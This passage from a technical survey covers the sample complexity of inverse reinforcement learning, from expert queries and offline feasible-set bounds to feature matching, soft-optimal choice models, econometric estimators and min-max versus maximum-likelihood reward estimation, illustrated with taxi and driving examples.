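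An optimal expert may alternate between equally good actions, and the learner can then miss one of them. If the expert takes an action with probability p, the chance that n queries all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 50, this is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 queries, and below 1% takes 90. For p = 0.01, getting it below 5% takes 299 queries.

Overlooking an action makes the estimated reward set too large. Suppose the driver turns left 95% of the time and right 5% of the time at some junction, and both turns lead to the same place. Since an optimal driver takes both, they must earn the same reward. A learner who has seen only left turns just requires that turning left earn at least as much as turning right. The estimated set contains every truly feasible reward and some it should exclude, such as a reward of 1 for left and −1 for right. The nearest truly feasible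 reward assigns 0 to both, so the Hausdorff distance is at least 1, no matter how rare the right turn is.

This is why the number of expert queries does not depend on the accuracy ε. It depends on the rarest action. Metelli and colleagues assume that the expert takes each action either never or with at least some known probability π_min. They prove that, for ε up to 1/2, some problem requires on average at least

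SH log(1/δ) / (8 log(1/(1 − π_min)))

queries, even when the learner knows the transitions. The proof compares an expert who always takes one action with an expert who takes a second action with probability π_min at a single state and stage. With probability (1 − π_min)ⁿ, n queries there give the same answers for both, and the learner has to check every state and stage where the second action might occur. As π_min goes to zero the bound goes to infinity, so no fixed number of queries is enough for all experts.

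For the town, with π_min = 0.05 and δ = 1/32, the bound is about 1,010 queries. A simple plan that makes 188 queries at every junction and stage, 22,560 in total, is enough to find every turn the driver ever takes. The fixed-size plan for learning the transitions to an accuracy of 0.1 took 241 million samples. (Metelli and colleagues also extend their uniform sampling algorithm to an unknown expert, and its expert queries match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The stopping rule as printed has an inequality the wrong way round, though. It adds a penalty once there are enough queries, where the proof needs the penalty to disappear.)

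In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai also consider a learner who names an action and is told whether the expert would ever take it, which avoids the problem of rare actions. If the learner can ask this anywhere in the town, 480 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify every turn the expert would ever take, however rare.

A state with no data can cause the opposite error. Metelli and colleagues' estimator then assigns every action there equal probability under the expert's policy. An optimal expert would act this way only if all the actions were equally good, so the estimated set of rewards becomes too small and may exclude the expert's own reward. The learner can soon correct this if it can query any state, but not if its dataset is fixed.

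### What a fixed dataset leaves open

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study a learner with two fixed sets of trajectories. One comes from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state and stage. The other comes from a behaviour policy, which can range from the expert's own policy to one that explores widely. For simplicity, they assume that the behaviour policy sometimes takes the expert's action in every state and stage the expert reaches.

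If the expert had to be optimal in every state, the data would support almost no firm conclusions. The expert might do anything in a state that appears in neither dataset, so a reward is certain to be feasible only if all actions there are equally good. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if every stage has at least one such state, the rewards certain to be feasible are nearly constant. After the first stage, the expert's recorded actions and all actions in unvisited states must earn the same amount, and other actions can't earn more. Lazzati and colleagues therefore use the looser definition of the feasible set, which only requires the expert to be optimal from the start.

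To judge whether a reward explains the expert's behavior, the learner may need to know where the actions that the expert avoids lead. Suppose a driver always takes the main road to the station, and nobody has recorded where the side road goes. The reward is 1 for reaching the airport and 0 for everything else. If the side road also leads to the station, the driver is optimal under this reward. If it leads to the airport, the driver misses a reward of 1 on every trip. The learner cannot find out which is true from more recordings of the main road.

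Lazzati and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take two environments that differ only in where an unrecorded action leads, and suppose that their feasible sets are a distance c apart. An algorithm accurate to within c/2 would have to return a set close to the first feasible set more than half the time in the first environment, and one close to the second more than half the time in the second. But the data have the same distribution in both environments, so the algorithm's output does too. No set is that close to both, and the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. The feasible set is therefore not learnable from such data, even with unlimited samples. (The theorem requires that some policy can reach a state missing from the data. If no policy can reach it, the gap is harmless.)

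The learner can still learn two sets that bound the feasible set, one inside it and one containing it. The smaller set contains the rewards that are feasible wherever the unrecorded actions lead, and the larger contains the rewards that are feasible for at least one possible outcome of those actions. In the example, the airport reward is only in the larger set. Adding a toll of 1 for the side road puts it in the smaller set too, since the side road then earns at most 0 in total. Adding a bonus of 0.5 instead of the toll excludes it from both. Lazzati and colleagues prove that their two sets are the largest learnable subset and the smallest learnable superset of the feasible set.

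With expert trajectories alone, the smaller set, which contains only rewards certain to be feasible, is disappointingly restrictive. An unrecorded action might lead to the same next states as the expert's action, in which case only the immediate reward matters. A reward in this set can therefore never assign a higher immediate reward to an unrecorded action than to the expert's action in the same state. This excludes rewards under which the expert gives up something now for a larger gain later. Lazzati and colleagues note that this restriction brings inverse reinforcement learning close to behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward.

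If recordings of the side road show that it leads to the airport, the learner can accept a reward of 0.5 for taking the side road and 1 for reaching the station, under which the driver gives up 0.5 to gain 1. Lazzati and colleagues prove that such a reward exists whenever the learner knows where an alternative action leads and that action's next-state probabilities differ from those of the expert's action. Data from a mediocre driver who tries many roads can thus reveal something about the expert's reward that no number of expert trajectories would.

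### How much data the two sets require

Lazzati and colleagues' simpler algorithm, IRLO, estimates the transitions and the expert's actions by counting and computes both sets from the estimates. The number of expert trajectories it needs is again independent of ε and is of order

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ρ_min)),

where ρ_min is the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert visits a state and takes an action there at a given stage. One visit per state and stage is enough, but the learner can no longer choose where to look. If the driver reaches some junction at the fifth turn in only 2% of shifts, it takes 149 recorded shifts for a 95% chance of seeing this once.

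The behaviour dataset has to give accurate transition probabilities, so its size does depend on ε. The main term is of order

H³Z log(1/δ)/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S),

where Z is the number of combinations of state, action and stage that the behaviour policy can reach. The error measure averages over the behaviour policy's visits, which excuses larger errors in places that it rarely goes. Lazzati and colleagues don't prove lower bounds, so a better algorithm may need less.

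IRLO's smaller set may contain a few infeasible rewards, and its larger set may omit a few feasible ones. A second algorithm, PIRLO, considers all transition probabilities within a margin of error around the estimates. Its smaller set contains only rewards under which the expert is optimal for every combination of these probabilities, and its larger set contains every reward under which the expert is optimal for at least one combination. With high probability, the true feasible set then lies between the two.

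This makes PIRLO useful for checking a proposed reward, which it can classify as almost certainly feasible, almost certainly infeasible, or undetermined by the data. The check takes roughly HS²A log S steps of computation. However, the required sample size has an extra term that grows with H⁶/ε² and with the inverse of the smallest probability, over the expert's states, that the behaviour policy visits the state and takes the expert's action there. Returning the empty set and the set of all rewards would also satisfy the bracketing property, so the property is informative only together with a bound on the error.

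### A penalty where data are thin

Zhao, Wang and Bai want a reward that is safe to train on. The estimated reward for a rarely recorded action can come out too high by chance, and a learner that optimizes the estimate will then favor that action. To prevent this, they use pessimism, a standard technique in reinforcement learning from fixed data, which lowers the estimate wherever data are scarce.

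The reward mapping is the formula from the previous section that turns any value function V and any penalties c into a feasible reward. The learner estimates the whole mapping, and the error measures the difference between the true and estimated rewards for the same V and c. This measure is at least as strict as the Hausdorff distance, which allows each reward to be matched with any reward in the other set.

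Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism, computes

r̂_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ p̂_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − c_h(s, a) · 1[no sign that the expert takes a in s at stage h] − b_h(s, a).

The new term b is a penalty for having little data. If the dataset contains n trials of action a in state s at stage h, the main part of b is proportional to √(v/n) + H/n, where v is the estimated variance of V over next states. This expression omits factors that are logarithmic in the size of the problem and one that depends on how many functions V the learner considers. The penalty is capped at a fixed multiple of H, which it reaches when n = 0. With high probability, b exceeds the estimation error for every s, a and h, so r̂ is never above the true reward r for the same V and c.

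Suppose also that r̂ and r give the expert values that differ by at most ε. Let π̂ be optimal under r̂, and write E for the expert's policy. The values at the start then satisfy

V^π̂(r) ≥ V^π̂(r̂) ≥ V^E(r̂) ≥ V^E(r) − ε.

The first step holds because r̂ never exceeds r, and the second holds because π̂ is optimal under r̂. Since the expert is optimal under r, training on r̂ loses at most ε. Without the penalty, the first step could fail.

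The amount of data needed depends on how well the behaviour policy covers the policy of interest, for which the values must be accurate. Each stage, state and action has a ratio, which is the probability that the policy of interest reaches that state and takes that action at that stage, divided by the same probability for the behaviour policy. The coverage coefficient C* is an upper bound on the sum of these ratios divided by HS. If the behaviour policy takes an action in some state a tenth as often as the policy of interest does, the ratio is 10. If it never takes that action there, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. If the expert is both the behaviour policy and the policy of interest, and takes only one action per state, every ratio is 1 and C* = 1 is enough.

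Zhao, Wang and Bai prove that, up to logarithmic factors, a number of trajectories of order

H⁴SC* log N/ε² + H²SC*/(π_min ε)

suffices. Here log N measures the richness of the class of functions V. It is at most of order S, and may be much smaller if the learner considers only a few functions. The second term is the cost of finding rare expert actions, and it vanishes if the data contain yes-or-no answers. It grows only as 1/ε, so at high accuracy it matters less than the first.

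If the expert is the policy of interest and rewards are at most 1 in size, H⁴ falls to H³ and the condition on π_min is no longer needed. With expert trajectories alone, the main term is then H³S log N/ε². The lower bound is of order H²SC* min(S, A)/ε². For the full class of functions V, the general upper bound therefore has the right dependence on S, C* and ε when there are at least as many actions as states. It is not known whether this also holds for the town, which has ten junctions and only four turns.

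Apart from log N, the upper bound resembles the known bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning from fixed data. Zhao, Wang and Bai conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder in this setting, which seems fair if the aim is good behaviour. With expert trajectories alone, however, every action that the expert avoids is missing from the data and gets the full penalty. A policy trained on the learned reward will therefore mostly do what the expert did, whichever V and c the learner picks, and the theorem does not identify which V and c correspond to the expert's own reward.

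Lazzati and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that the reward mapping assumes the expert is optimal in every state. Partial data can't establish this, so part of the error remains even with unlimited samples. They also find it odd that the guarantee needs good coverage at all, since a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others always makes the expert optimal.

A learner who can explore may be able to collect data with better coverage. Zhao, Wang and Bai's second algorithm first explores the environment without a reward to find a behaviour policy that covers every other policy reasonably well, then applies the pessimistic method to new data from that policy. Its bound replaces C* with the number of actions A and holds for all policies at once. But the theorem requires ε to be at most 1/(H⁹S⁶A⁶), which is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for the town, so it describes how the sample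 size grows as ε approaches zero and is of little use for practical accuracies.

### Rewards built from known features

Much of this difficulty comes from allowing an arbitrary reward for every state and action. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, each between 0 and 1. For the taxi, one feature might be whether a passenger is aboard and another whether the cab is on a toll road. The reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the vector of features and w is the vector of unknown weights, whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

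For any policy π, let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The value of the policy is w · μ(π), so the k numbers in μ contain everything about a policy that affects its value. If the learner finds a policy π̃ whose totals are close to the expert's, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|w · μ(π̃) − w · μ(E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ(E)‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(π̃) − μ(E)‖₂,

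where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. The last step uses the fact that w has length at most 1. An error of ε in the features costs at most ε in value, under every permitted w.

The learner estimates μ(E) by averaging over m expert trajectories. Each feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a number between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. The chance that any of the k scaled averages is off by more than t is at most 2k exp(−2mt²). Abbeel and Ng choose t = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Every feature total is then within ε/(2√k), and the whole list within ε/2 in Euclidean distance. Solving for m gives

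m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The other ε/2 allows the search to stop before it matches the estimate exactly. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 takes about 10 million trajectories. Values can be as large as 100 here, so a loss of 1 is one percent of the largest possible value. The bound does not depend on the number of states.

Abbeel and Ng start from a random policy. In each round, they find the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then compute the best policy for those weights. They stop when the margin is small. Some mixture of the policies, which draws one at random at the start and keeps to it, then comes close to the expert's features.

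### Cutting trajectories short

Since each feature is at most 1, the part of a total that recordings of H steps leave out is at most

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1 − γ).

To keep the bias from shortened recordings below ε, each recording needs H ≥ log(ε(1 − γ))/log γ steps. With γ = 0.99, reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 raises this minimum only from 459 to 688, because the bias shrinks exponentially with length. The sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories. If the features lie between 0 and 1, the direction of the bias is also known, since shortening a recording can only make a total too small.

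When recording time is limited, longer demonstrations mean fewer of them. The table shows different ways to divide 100,000 recorded steps into demonstrations when γ = 0.99. For each, it gives the 95% Hoeffding bound on the sampling error of a single feature total and the largest possible truncation bias.

| Steps per trajectory | Trajectories | Sampling error, at most | Truncation bias, at most | Sum |
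|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| 250 | 400 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 14.3 |
| 500 | 200 | 9.5 | 0.7 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 13.6 | 0.004 | 13.6 |

Many short recordings give the worst estimate here. A learner who looked only at the scatter between trajectories would think the estimate was precise and miss an error more than ten times as large as the scatter implies.

### Experiments in a grid and on a simulated road

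Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The learner knew the transition probabilities, and the features indicated which region the agent was in.

Inverse reinforcement learning needed only a few expert trajectories to come close to the expert's performance, and fewer still when the learner knew which regions carried rewards. Copying the expert's action in states seen before, and moving at random elsewhere, needed far more. Two other methods, which used a single rule for each region, did better than copying at first but never reached the expert's level because one rule per region is too crude.

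These results took far fewer trajectories than the 10 million in the bound, which has to cover the worst case. The score was also somewhat generous, because it used the best policy the algorithm had found, as judged by the true reward, which a learner in practice would not know.

In a driving simulator, either Abbeel or Ng demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The car moved faster than all the others and could change lanes or leave the road. The 15 features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng inspected the resulting policies and picked one for each style. The table shows the share of time spent in each situation for three of the styles, first in the demonstration and then under the learned policy.

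| Style | Colliding | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% / 0.01% | 20% / 23% | 60% / 60% |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 12% / 13% | 47% / 32% | 47% / 58% |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6% / 5% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

The learned policies clearly have the right style, although the match is loose for the driver who tries to hit other cars. With a single demonstration per style, it is hard to know how much of the mismatch comes from sampling error. The loss in value could not be measured because nobody had written down a true reward for these styles.

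### Fewer trajectories, and sometimes a better policy

Three years later, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a bound without the factor k:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The factor came from converting errors in single features into a Euclidean distance. The conversion is unnecessary because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the error in value can't exceed the largest error in any one feature. The number of features now appears only in the logarithm.

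The ε′ in this formula is at most a third of ε, and smaller if there are other sources of error. With 64 features and the same settings as before, the bound is about 1.4 million trajectories instead of 10 million. With fewer than nine features, it is higher than Abbeel and Ng's. Syed and Schapire believe that the saving applies to the earlier algorithm too. It does at least in the case that Abbeel and Ng prove in full, where some mixture of policies matches the estimated features exactly. Splitting ε in half as they did, and using the largest error in any single feature, lowers their bound to about 157,000 trajectories.

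Other sources of error reduce the sampling error that can be allowed for a given total error ε. From ε, Syed and Schapire subtract 2ε_H for truncation and 2ε_R/(1 − γ) for features that can't express the true reward, where ε_R is the largest error in any state of the best weighted sum of features. They also subtract terms for approximate computation. With γ = 0.99, an ε_R of just 0.01 makes the feature term 2, so no number of trajectories can guarantee ε = 1.

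Another drawback of matching the expert's features is that the learner does almost as badly as a bad expert. Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a mixture of policies and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner do as badly as possible relative to the expert. The opponent's weights can't be negative, so the designer must know whether each feature is good or bad. Their algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards the features on which the learner lags behind the expert and computes the best policy for the new weights. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's method.

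The resulting policy's value is at least the expert's value plus v* − ε, where v* is the value of the game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is also the smallest gap between the optimal value and the expert's value over all permitted weights. This gap is zero if the expert is optimal under some permitted weights. Otherwise, v* is positive, and with enough data the learner is certain to outperform the expert.

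### Good imitation with the wrong reward

None of these guarantees for feature matching apply to the weights themselves. They hold because the learner's policy does well under every permitted w, so the learner does not need to identify the expert's. In Syed and Schapire's method, an opponent chooses the weights to make the learner perform as badly as possible relative to the expert. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. It produces new weights in every round, and the mixture that matches the expert generally combines policies that are optimal for different weights.

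Sampling error makes the weights from late rounds especially unreliable as evidence about the reward. In a simpler version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the new weights are the difference between the expert's estimated features and the closest match so far. Once this difference is about as small as the error in the estimate, its direction may depend more on chance than on what the expert wants.

The policy learned from the driver who stayed in the middle lane also spent all its time there. Its reward weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane, and about −0.01 and −0.02 for driving off the road on the left and right. The driver never used the other lanes or left the road, so the demonstration contains no information about how these alternatives compare. Taken literally, the weights mean that the driver would much rather leave the road than use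 the right lane. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a car that optimized this reward would probably drive on the verge.

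## Estimating rewards from experts who choose at random

If the driver who kept to the middle lane had used the right lane on one trip in ten and the verge on one in a thousand, a learner could have inferred that the driver preferred the right lane to the verge, and by how much. To infer this, the learner needs a model that relates how often an expert chooses an action to how good the action is.

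The usual model is a soft-optimal expert, who chooses at random, with better actions exponentially more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/β).

The sum runs over all actions b, and the temperature β sets how random the choices are. Suppose turning left is worth 12 and turning right is worth 10. The driver turns left 55% of the time if β = 10, 88% if β = 1 and 98% if β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, the driver's choices become optimal.

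*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes two ways to derive this formula. The machine learning derivation assumes that the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus of β times the entropy of each choice, which measures its randomness. The economics derivation assumes that every action has a random extra payoff at each step, which the expert sees but the learner does not. If these payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution with scale β, the choice probabilities are the same as in the first derivation. Q includes the future bonuses or payoffs, and the value of a state is V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/β).

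If the reward can take any form, every policy that gives each action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so choices alone cannot show that the model is wrong. Under the model, a driver who turns right by mistake once in ten trips will seem to find turning right fairly attractive.

### Reward differences from choice frequencies

Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state and taking logarithms gives

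Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = β log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)).

Each ratio of frequencies therefore measures a difference in value.

In the simplest case, the expert chooses once between two actions, so each action's value is its reward. If β = 1 and the expert takes the better action with probability p, that action's reward is higher by log(p/(1 − p)). The learner estimates this difference by replacing p with the fraction of observations in which the expert takes that action. With n observations, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np(1 − p)).

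| Probability of the first action | True reward difference | Standard error with 100 observations | Chance that the other action never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | negligible |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.2 | 90% |

When the other action never appears, the estimated difference is infinite. Even the finite estimates are coarse when p = 0.99. The rare action has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, which gives 4.60, the highest possible finite estimate, and an 18% chance of appearing twice, which gives 3.89.

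The estimate is also biased, because the logarithm changes more when a rare action appears too seldom than when it appears too often. With p = 0.9 and 100 observations, the estimated difference is about 0.05 too high on average, excluding the rare samples that give an infinite estimate. This bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, so it matters mainly in small samples.

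An expert can be too random or too consistent to be informative. Suppose the true reward difference is 1 and the learner has 100 observations. The standard error is smallest, at about 0.15, when β is about 0.42 and the expert picks the better action 92% of the time. With β = 5, the choices are close to coin tosses and the standard error is 1.0. With β = 0.1, the expert picks the worse action about once in 22,000 choices, so the learner will almost certainly not see it.

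These calculations assume that the learner knows the temperature β. Choices determine only the ratio r/β, so a learner who assumes twice the true temperature will infer reward differences twice as large but still rank the rewards correctly.

### From values to rewards

When choices have later consequences, the log-ratios give differences in Q, which combine the immediate reward with everything that follows. Since Q(s, a) = V(s) + β log π(a | s), separating out the reward gives

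r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + β log π(a | s).

This has the same form as the formula for an exactly optimal expert, with −β log π(a | s) in place of the free penalty c. The expert's choices therefore determine the penalty for every action but not V, so even perfect data leave the reward ambiguous, and the learner needs another rule to choose V.

Estimating log π separately for every state and stage takes a lot of data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in log π(a | s) by e/(α − e), where e is the error in the estimated probability and α is a lower limit on the true probability. For an action with probability 0.01, estimating log π(a | s) to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 2.2 million observations of the state under this bound, while the normal approximation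 suggests about 38,000. Much of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the low variance of a rare action's observed frequency.

Shehab and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 25 cells with five actions and 50 time steps, where the reward changed at five random times. The method selects the reward with the fewest changes that fits the estimated probabilities within the error bound. It found an average of only 1.1 changes with 200,000 trajectories and 3.5 with a million. With 8 million, it found all five.

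A rough calculation shows why so many trajectories were needed. If visits are spread evenly, 200,000 trajectories give 8,000 visits to each cell at each time step. At the confidence level used in the experiment, the logarithm of a probability of 0.2 is uncertain by about 0.14. The smallest of the five changes altered each reward by at most 0.1, so a constant reward would often have fitted just as well. With 8 million trajectories, the uncertainty falls to about 0.02.

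### The same problem in economics

Economists call this kind of model dynamic discrete choice. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm solves the whole decision problem for one set of reward parameters, checks how well the solution fits the recorded decisions, adjusts the parameters and starts again.

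Hotz and Miller (1992), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoid solving the problem repeatedly by estimating choice probabilities from the frequencies of observed choices and expressing future values in terms of these probabilities. The method relies on an inversion theorem, which Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994), in *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, describe as a one-to-one mapping between values and choice probabilities. For Gumbel payoffs, this mapping takes the form of the logarithm of the probability ratio. Hotz and Miller proved that their estimates of the reward parameters are consistent and approximately normal in large samples, and applied the method to couples' decisions about contraception and having children.

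In small samples, errors in the estimated choice probabilities carry over into the reward parameters. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that the resulting bias can be serious. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed using the estimated rewards to compute new choice probabilities, putting these in place of the observed frequencies, and estimating the rewards again. Repeating this reduces the bias when there is a single decision maker. For games, in which several agents respond to each other, the survey says that work is still needed on a method that takes little computation and is guaranteed to reduce the bias.

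### Maximum likelihood and min-max estimation

A learner can also fit one reward to all the data at once. Maximum likelihood estimation, which Rust's algorithm uses, picks the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the recorded actions most probable.

The alternative is min-max estimation, also known as maximum causal entropy IRL. Let J*(r) be the highest total of expected reward and entropy bonus that any policy can attain under r. The learner picks the reward that minimizes

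J*(r) − (average total reward of the recorded trajectories under r).

The name comes from minimizing, over rewards, a quantity that contains a maximum over policies. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ, and the weights are unrestricted, the minimum occurs where the soft-optimal policy has the same expected feature totals as the recordings. Abbeel and Ng also matched features, but with a mixture of policies that were optimal for different weights. With the entropy bonus, each set of weights has exactly one optimal policy.

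Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the two estimators agree. For every trajectory,

min-max loss + luck = β × negative log-likelihood.

Luck is the sum of the differences between the value of each state reached and its expected value just before the transition. With unlimited data, it averages to zero, so both estimators give the same rewards. Their results also match on any finite dataset if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, since luck is then always zero. Otherwise, the recorded drivers may have been luckier than average, and the two estimates differ.

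### Squared errors that fall as 1/n

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse the min-max estimator for rewards with d features. The learner knows the environment and has n independent expert trajectories. Let w be the weights that unlimited data would give and ŵ the estimate. The error is

(ŵ − w)ᵀ K (ŵ − w),

where K is the matrix of second derivatives of J* at w. It measures curvature, which is high in directions where a small change in the weights changes behaviour a lot. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the error is at most

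d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²),

provided n is large enough. B is a limit on the length of the vector of feature totals, λ is the lowest curvature in any direction, and d* is the effective dimension, which equals βd in the simplest case. The second term soon becomes negligible.

A similar bound applies to behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's trajectory distribution to the learner's exceeds the lowest value possible with these features by an amount that also falls as 1/n. This holds even if the expert is not soft-optimal for any weighted sum of the features.

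Earlier bounds on the excess loss, including one that follows from Syed and Schapire's work, fell as 1/√n and grew with the square of the horizon. Reducing the excess loss tenfold takes about ten times as many trajectories under the new bound, compared with 100 times as many under the earlier ones. The weights still converge at the usual rate, however. Their squared error falls as 1/n, so their error falls as 1/√n, like the standard errors in the two-action example.

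In that example, weighting by K largely removes the effect of p on the squared error. With β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), and the weighted squared error averages about 1/n. With 100 observations, it is about 0.01 for both p = 0.9 and p = 0.99, although the standard error of the reward difference is three times as large for p = 0.99.

### Why the bound needs curvature and enough data

The proof starts from the fact that an error in the recorded feature averages only adds a linear term to the min-max loss, because J* does not depend on the demonstrations. The slope of this term is of order 1/√n, and it moves the minimizer by the slope divided by the curvature. Near its minimum, the true loss grows with the square of the distance from the minimizer, so the true loss at the new minimizer is only of order 1/n above its lowest value.

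This argument fails if the bowl is flat in some direction, which happens when two different sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. The theorem therefore requires λ to be positive. If it is not, the result still holds for the combinations of weights that affect behaviour.

The bowl could also flatten out away from its lowest point. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the curvature changes by at most a factor of e within a certain region around w. The estimate is likely to fall within this region once n is at least of order

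(G log(1/δ)/(βλ)) × max(G d*/β, B).

G bounds the total advantage, measured in features, that a trajectory can accumulate. G = 2HB always works, and G = 2B is enough in a deterministic environment. A version of the theorem that requires no minimum sample size has larger constants, which depend on how large the weights may be.

Rare actions lower the curvature, which raises the minimum sample size. For the two-action example with 95% confidence, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 820 observations when p = 0.9 and about 7,460 when p = 0.99. With p = 0.9 and 820 observations, the theorem limits the error in the reward difference to about 0.8. The normal approximation gives 0.23, so the theorem's bound is quite loose in this case.

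### The lower bound and the effect of luck

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no estimator can do much better in a deterministic environment. Even if the learner already knows the weights roughly, some weights in that neighbourhood give a weighted squared error of at least order βd/n with probability one half, once n is large. The proof constructs many sets of weights so close together that no estimator can reliably distinguish them from n trajectories. When the expert is soft-optimal for some weights and transitions are deterministic, d* equals βd, so the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

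Random transitions can make d* much larger than βd. Suppose a driver chooses between two streets, with a passenger on the first with probability 0.75 and on the second with probability 0.25. The driver earns a reward w for each passenger, and β = 1. If the driver picks the first street 90% of the time, w is 4.39. Maximum likelihood uses only the choice of street, while the min-max estimator matches the number of passengers the driver picked up, which also depends on luck. Here βd is 1 but d* is 9.3, so the min-max estimator needs 9.3 times as many trips for the same accuracy. After 1,000 trips, its standard error is 0.64, compared with 0.21 for maximum likelihood.

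Maximum likelihood therefore looks like the better choice, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect it to close the gap to the lower bound when the expert is soft-optimal. However, it can be hard to compute. The min-max loss is convex, so a search that always moves downhill ends up at the best reward. The same search on the negative log-likelihood is not guaranteed to do so when transitions are random. In a two-stage example with a single recorded trajectory, the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at one reward and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them. It is not known whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute in random environments, even small ones.

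Behavioural cloning reaches the same rate of d/n when a simple formula with d parameters describes the expert's policy. IRL therefore needs fewer samples mainly when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. The results are purely theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call for experiments to test how they carry over to practical problems.

### Estimating the policy first and the reward second

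Another approach, similar to Hotz and Miller's, is to estimate the policy by any convenient method and then use the formula for r to compute a reward from it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* develops this into a method called GenPQR. The learner fixes V by picking a reference policy μ and specifying its average reward g(s) in each state. The simplest reference policy always takes one anchor action whose reward is known, such as waiting at the taxi rank for a reward of 0.

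With β = 1, a classifier first estimates log π(a | s) from the recorded choices. A series of regressions then estimates the Q-function of μ under the artificial reward log π(a | s) − g(s). The recovered reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

Averaging both sides over μ gives g(s), as required.

The error in this reward, as a root mean square over the expert's visits, is at most

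√C × [error in Q + (1 + γ√C′/(1 − γ)) × error in log π].

C is the largest ratio of μ(a | s) to π(a | s). C′ is C multiplied by two factors that account for differences between the states in the data and those that μ would visit in the long run. If the expert takes the anchor action with probability 0.05 in some state, C is 20 and C′ is at least 20. With γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies an error in log π by 184 or more. If the reference policy is the expert's own, and the data reflect its long-run behaviour, C and C′ are both 1 and the multiplier is 10. But the learner then must know the expert's average reward in every state.

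The experiments compare GenPQR with an older method, DeepPQR, which learns the value of the anchor action only from transitions where the expert took it, whereas GenPQR uses all the transitions. Both methods started from the same estimated policy, and the table gives the mean squared error of the estimated reward over 100 runs.

| Trajectories | Share of choices that are the anchor action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
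|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when data on the anchor action are scarce. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions to choose from, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

Another experiment used the expert's own policy as the reference and took the average rewards from a second dataset, which recorded outcomes but not actions. With 5,000 of these extra trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action. With only 100, the two errors did not clearly differ.

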